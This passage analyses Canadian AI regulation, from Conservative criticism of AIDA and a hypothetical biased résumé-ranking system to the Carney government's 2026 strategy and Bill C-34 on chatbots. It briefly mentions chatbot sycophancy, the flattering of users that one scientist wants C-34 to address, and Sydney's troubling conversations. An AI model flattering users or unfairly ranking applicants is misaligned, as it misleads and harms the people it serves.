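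She wanted MPs to learn about the technology first. She and Senator Colin Deacon were setting up a working group open to members of all parties in both chambers. Parliament would then agree on principles for AI and direct the government to follow them. One principle she suggested was working with other countries, because experts feared a patchwork of national rules. She mentioned a proposal by Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel for an international AI agency similar to the one for civil aviation.

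Another was to encourage research while checking safety, as governments do with medicines. Drug companies can study a new compound freely, but need clinical trials and a regulator's approval before selling it widely. In an article that February, she and Marcus had suggested that governments could pause the deployment of new AI while they set up a similar process. She listed the idea among several for the House to consider, and did not ask it to impose a pause. She said companies were racing to release products before they had solved alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend. Microsoft had released its Sydney chatbot despite knowing about its troubling conversations with users, which she took as proof that the industry could not regulate itself.

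Some of this is hard to reconcile with a lighter-touch policy. Under AIDA, even as amended, a company could have put a high-impact system on the market without the government's approval. Rules modelled on drug trials would have required approval first, a much heavier burden. But she also warned that "wrong-headed interventions" could halt growth, and wanted fast, flexible rules written by experts. She seems to have thought that most AI needed room to develop but that the most powerful new systems might need stricter control than the Liberals proposed. She did not say how to determine which systems those were.

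She also warned that "rigid definitions will become quickly outdated", while Perkins wanted more definitions in the act. Their positions are compatible if Parliament defines the law's purposes and limits and leaves technical terms flexible, but neither explained how to do that.

Rempel Garner later wrote a bill on a related subject, C-412, which was the Conservative answer to the Liberals' online harms bill. Matt Hatfield of OpenMedia expected a Conservative government to bring back something close to it. He thought the party was short-sighted to oppose a regulator, since regulators could get better results for people than the courts in such a complex area. The Wire Report counted C-412 among the bills that died at prorogation. As a private member's bill, it would normally have survived until Parliament was dissolved for the election, but it never got past first reading.

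### An example: software that ranks job applicants

A hypothetical case shows how much the Conservatives had left open. Suppose an Ontario company sells software that ranks job applicants by their résumés, and a retailer uses it to hire staff in five provinces. The software, trained on the retailer's past hiring decisions, ranks women below equally qualified men.

Under the 2022 text, the company would have had to decide whether its product was high-impact, but it could not have known what counted until cabinet issued the criteria. The amendments would have settled the question by including hiring in the first class of high-impact systems. The company would have had duties before it sold the software, and the retailer would have had others while using it. A specialist in privacy law and AI governance later told MPs that the bill's oversight of such systems was "predominantly light-touch",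 according to openparliament.ca, in contrast to Perkins's description of "massive overreach".

Perkins's approach would have moved more detail into the act. MPs would have had to decide, for example, how the company must test for bias and how large a gap between men and women was acceptable. The company would have known its obligations as soon as the act passed, and could not have been fined for breaking a rule that Parliament had not seen. But Perkins never proposed wording for such rules and did not say who would investigate a rejected applicant's complaint.

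AIDA would not have applied if a federal department used the same software, but his colleague Williams's criticism implies that it should have. A strict version of the drug-trial model favoured by Rempel Garner, another colleague, would have required the company to show that the software was safe before any employer could use it, though she may have had only more powerful systems in mind.

The example also shows a weakness in the two ideas Perkins put to witnesses. Software that ranks résumés can decide who gets an interview even if it is simple and needs little computing power. A law that sorted AI by technical level or computing power could miss it, while AIDA's list, which sorted systems by use, would have covered it.

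### The government's case for regulations

The Liberals left much of the law to regulations so that it could "grow and evolve over time", as Champagne told the House in November 2022, according to openparliament.ca. The law would set clear limits on the worst conduct immediately, and the government would work out other rules with industry and civil society. Ya'ara Saks, a Liberal parliamentary secretary, added that flexible ways of complying would help small and medium-sized businesses.

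Some witnesses agreed that a detailed statute would become outdated. Ashley Casovan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals said it was hard to write a single lasting framework for technology that changes so fast, and thought that technical standards, which AIDA already allowed for, would help keep the framework current. According to openparliament.ca, an industry witness said that no list of high-impact uses could capture everything AI would become, so Canada should "start somewhere", but that the definitions were a little too broad. But Bianca Wylie of Digital Public told the committee that it was letting a minister legislate "on the fly", and asked it to remove AIDA from the bill.

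ChatGPT's arrival is good evidence for the government's premise, since detailed definitions from June 2022 might have missed it. But the government then decided it had to amend the bill to deal with general-purpose systems, so it still had to go back to Parliament despite the bill's flexible design. Regulations might also have been slow. Rempel Garner complained that the final ones were years away.

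The government's argument is strongest for technical matters such as testing methods, which officials may need to update often. It is much weaker for the basic questions of which uses the law covers and what conduct it punishes. Parliament can answer those questions itself and let officials update the rest, and the 2023 amendments moved in that direction. Perkins's principle would have allowed this, because he objected only to regulations on matters the law did not define. By 2024, he and the government disagreed mainly about how much detail belonged in the act and how much power the minister should have.

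## Growth policy, narrow rules and what Canada did next

Eight days after the bill died, Perkins said a Conservative government would rely less on subsidies and more on the tax code to help technology companies. Osman (2025) reported the interview in *Conservatives plan to scrap subsidies, use tax code to spur innovation*, published by The Logic on 14 January 2025. The article does not discuss AIDA or AI regulation, and Perkins stressed that he could not say which policies or program cuts the party's platform would contain.

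### Tax credits and Canadian ownership

Perkins said public money would still be available to companies, but not "in subsidies the way it is now". He thought two of the government's main investment programs, the Canada Growth Fund and the $18.5 billion Strategic Innovation Fund, were not producing results. He also complained that Canada paid for inventions and then lost them, and said "we need to own what we create". He wanted to direct support to domestic companies, make more Canadian venture capital available to startups and keep intellectual property in the country.

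He would therefore have changed the $3 billion Scientific Research and Experimental Development tax credit, which he said used taxpayers' money to subsidize "inventions by foreign multinationals". According to the finance department, Canadian-controlled businesses claimed 75% of the credits, so his complaint applied to about a quarter of the money. He also suggested that other industries could copy flow-through shares, which mining and energy companies use to give investors a tax break for financing exploration and development.

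Benjamin Bergen, president of the Council of Canadian Innovators, a technology business group, said several of these ideas closely matched the council's proposals. AI companies would presumably have benefited along with other companies. But a tax credit doesn't help a job applicant whom an AI system wrongly rejects, which is the kind of harm AIDA addressed.

### The 2025 platform

The Conservative platform of April 2025 contained only one policy aimed specifically at the AI sector, a proposed cut of $2.28 billion to existing AI programs, according to Hemmadi (2025) in *The Conservatives and Liberals offer totally different visions for AI*. The platform did not name the programs, and the party did not answer The Logic's questions. The cut nearly matched the amount the Liberals had pledged in their 2024 budget for AI computing power and other AI programs. Poilievre said other promises would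 encourage companies to build data centres, including a tax deferral on capital gains reinvested in Canada and zones with ready-made permits for major projects.

The cut fits Perkins's dislike of subsidies. But the tax proposal aimed specifically at AI came from the Liberals, who proposed refunding 20% of what small and medium-sized businesses spent on adopting it. They also proposed flow-through shares for research, three months after Perkins raised the idea.

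The Conservative platform did promise one kind of AI rule, "new laws for AI deepfakes of intimate images". The Liberals had nearly the same policy, promising to make it a crime to distribute sexual deepfakes without consent. Both promises appear in a list of the parties' commitments on children's online safety that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity, published after the election.

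### Forecasts of a Conservative AI policy

In January 2025 a Conservative government looked likely. The polling site 338Canada projected that the party would win between 208 and 255 seats, with 172 needed for a majority. Observers had to infer what the party would do about AI.

Based on remarks by Perkins and Michelle Rempel Garner, Attard-Frost expected a Conservative government to take a lighter approach than AIDA's, promoting innovation for economic growth, relying on existing laws where it could, and legislating only for specific high-risk uses. Barry Sookman told the IAPP that he could imagine narrow laws on issues such as deepfakes and the transparency of AI models. He thought Conservatives would want to stay closer to US policy than the Liberals had, and might be reluctant to introduce an AI bill right away. Constantine Karbaliotis also expected the Conservatives to lean towards the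 "hands-off" approach that people predicted from the Trump administration.

Baker McKenzie, by contrast, read the parliamentary record as showing that every major party agreed Canada needed a comprehensive national framework for AI. Some of what Conservatives said about AIDA supports that reading, including Ryan Williams's promise of "great legislation". The Conservative platform fits the narrower forecasts better, since deepfakes were the only AI problem for which it is known to have promised a law. The Conservative government they all tried to predict never took office, so these forecasts can't be tested.

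### One general act or several narrow laws

There are serious arguments for the approach that observers expected the Conservatives to take. In *AI Regulation in Canada*, Sookman (2026) made the case for it to the industry committee, which was by then studying AI in Canada's strategic industries. He first argued that rules found only in Canada would delay products or keep them out. Many international companies launch products first where sales are largest and compliance is easiest, and Canada is rarely their most important market.

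Drawing on his practice as a technology lawyer, he added that an AI product usually involves a chain of contracts between the model's developer, application makers, consultants and the final user. When a law like AIDA applies, or might one day, the parties have to settle who bears the risk of breaking it, which slows negotiations and sometimes stops them.

Sookman therefore wanted Canada to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself, because he expects AI to become as common as electricity. Existing regulators would oversee most uses. The federal banking regulator already has a guideline on the risks of models, including AI models, and Health Canada could handle medical uses. He made exceptions for AI that controls critical infrastructure and for increasingly autonomous "frontier" systems, the most advanced models. He thought frontier systems warranted caution because of possible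 catastrophes, by which he meant a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

His evidence on contracts is one lawyer's experience, without figures. He also observed that businesses had adopted AI faster during a period with no federal AI law. This shows that businesses would use AI without such a law, but not that a law would have slowed adoption.

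Stevenson and da Mota, in *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It*, add that 85% of Canadian technology firms have fewer than ten employees and no dedicated compliance team. A Canadian rulebook would add to the foreign ones these firms already face. They propose that countries agree to accept each other's safety assessments, with domestic rules only where Canada has particular needs, such as Indigenous data rights or French-language obligations. They also cite a study that found only a third of the high-potential startups Canadians launched in 2024 had kept their headquarters in Canada. This is weak evidence against an AI act, because Canada did not have one.

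Teresa Scassa objected that dropping AIDA could itself damage trade. She told the IAPP that the Trudeau government had been working to have the European Union accept compliance with AIDA's standards as compliance with the EU's AI Act, which would have let a Canadian company satisfy both laws at once. Without a Canadian act, that plan was at risk, and closer alignment with Washington could strain relations with Europe. Sookman also wanted rules that matched those of trading partners, but he told the committee that he did not mean the EU's.

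Which of them is right depends partly on where a company sells. An exporter to Europe has to follow European rules anyway. AIDA would have saved it work only if the EU had agreed to recognize Canadian compliance, which was still a goal when the bill died. For a company that sells mainly in the United States, AIDA would have been mostly an extra cost. Stevenson and da Mota point to a new Canada–EU council that has discussed coordination on AI, so Canada can pursue Scassa's aim without a general act. But they don't report any agreement to accept Canadian assessments.

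Gaps are a harder problem for the narrow approach. A bank has a regulator that understands its models, but the retailer in the earlier example, which used software to rank job applicants, has no equivalent. A rejected woman could complain under provincial human rights law, but she would first have to suspect that the software had marked her down. AIDA would have required the software company to check for that bias before anyone applied. General-purpose models are also hard to assign to a sector, because the same model can give medical advice and screen résumés.

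Parliament could fill such gaps with laws that each cover one use of AI across all sectors. Sookman's examples from American states include laws on high-impact automated decisions and algorithmic discrimination. But if Parliament passed enough of these laws, they would cover nearly the same uses as AIDA's amended high-impact list, through several acts and regulators.

### What the Liberals did after the election

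The Liberals, now led by Mark Carney, won the April 2025 election in which Perkins lost his seat. Carney then moved away from AIDA, and by August Geist (2025) had noticed a trend of him distancing himself from Trudeau's digital policies, including on AI regulation. Baker McKenzie had called it "fairly safe to assume" that a new Liberal government would use AIDA as a guide, but so far it has not. Karbaliotis came closer, predicting that the Liberals would bring back the privacy reforms without AIDA and look at AI separately.

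On 4 June 2026 the government launched a national strategy called "AI for All". The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) described Canada as "among the slowest countries to adopt AI at scale", and the strategy aims to raise adoption from 12% to 60% by 2034. ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* argues that people must trust AI before they will use it, a claim Sookman had disputed in his testimony to the industry committee.

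In place of one AI act, the government introduced several bills on particular problems. Evan Solomon, the minister of artificial intelligence, described them in BetaKit's *Q&A*:

- the Protecting Victims Act, which makes it illegal to share sexualized images of people without their consent;
- the Strong and Free Elections Act, which deals with deepfakes in elections;
- Bill C-36, on privacy and consumer data;
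- the Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, which also covers AI chatbots.

As he described them, none of these is about AI in hiring, lending or policing. Privacy and AI are now in separate bills, as Perkins had wanted, although the new social media regulator would also have a privacy commissioner.

By the time MPs left for the summer in June 2026, the government had passed its bill criminalizing AI-generated sexual deepfakes, according to iNFOnews' *MPs head home for summer break*. This is close to what Sookman had imagined a Conservative government doing. It also matches what Poilievre had asked for in an undated Conservative Party of Canada statement, where he said such acts should lead to police investigations, trials and jail, and not be "pushed off to new bureaucracy". Such a law punishes the person who shares the image, whereas AIDA's duties fell on companies.

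The Conservatives attacked the AI strategy but did not propose an AI law in its place. Melissa Lantsman, the party's deputy leader, said in a party statement that the strategy lacked detail on privacy, jobs and "what happens when things go wrong". Like Perkins, she wanted intellectual property developed in Canada to stay there. She also said Conservatives had long supported "expanding sovereign computing", meaning computing capacity under Canadian control. That is hard to reconcile with the party's 2025 platform, which proposed a cut almost the same size as the Liberal package that funded sovereign computing.

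### Bill C-34 and the Conservative response

The government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026. It would require AI chatbot companies to act "responsibly", according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). They would have to reduce the risk that their chatbots communicate harmful content, and have protocols for conversations that involve suicide, self-harm or violence. A new Digital Safety Commission would oversee the rules. Large social media services would have to bar users under 16 from holding accounts until the commission approved the services' safety plans.

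Even people who welcomed the bill saw gaps in it. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of AI Governance and Safety Canada, thought its effectiveness would depend on how the government worked out the details. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, wanted it to do more about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with their users (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation*).

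C-34 is much narrower than AIDA, but it shares the feature Perkins disliked most, a reliance on future regulations. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, writes that the bill leaves dozens of key issues to them. One government defence was that a bill covering everything would run to 1,500 pages.

Conservative MPs have made complaints similar to those Perkins made about AIDA. Jacob Mantle told the House that, by the government's own estimates, the regulator would probably need 12 to 18 months or more to start work and make its rules, while millions of people would have to verify their age immediately. Tamara Kronis objected that restrictions the government called temporary had no expiry date. *MPs eager to move forward on C-34* (Collins, 2026) quotes Rachael Thomas as seeing "big questions" about the commission's authority. The party has also campaigned against the bill's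 definition of hateful content and wants the stricter test from criminal law. None of these objections is about the duties on chatbot companies.

Conservatives do not oppose all regulation of online services. Rempel Garner's *Bill C-216* (Parliament of Canada, 2025) would require platforms to make sure they do not use minors' personal data in ways that could harm them.

C-34 was not yet law in early December 2026. The House heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The Liberals have held a majority since April 2026, after five opposition MPs joined them and they won three by-elections. They can therefore vote down Conservative amendments, which they could not be sure of doing when C-27 was in committee.

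Canada's policy is now to promote AI and pass narrow laws, much as observers had expected from the Conservatives, but this does not show that Perkins influenced it. He had been out of Parliament for more than a year when the government introduced C-34, and the Liberals had campaigned on their own promise to criminalize sexual deepfakes. The Digital Safety Commission was a Liberal idea that Conservatives had opposed. Even the Liberal proposal for flow-through shares may have come from clean technology companies, which had already lobbied for them.
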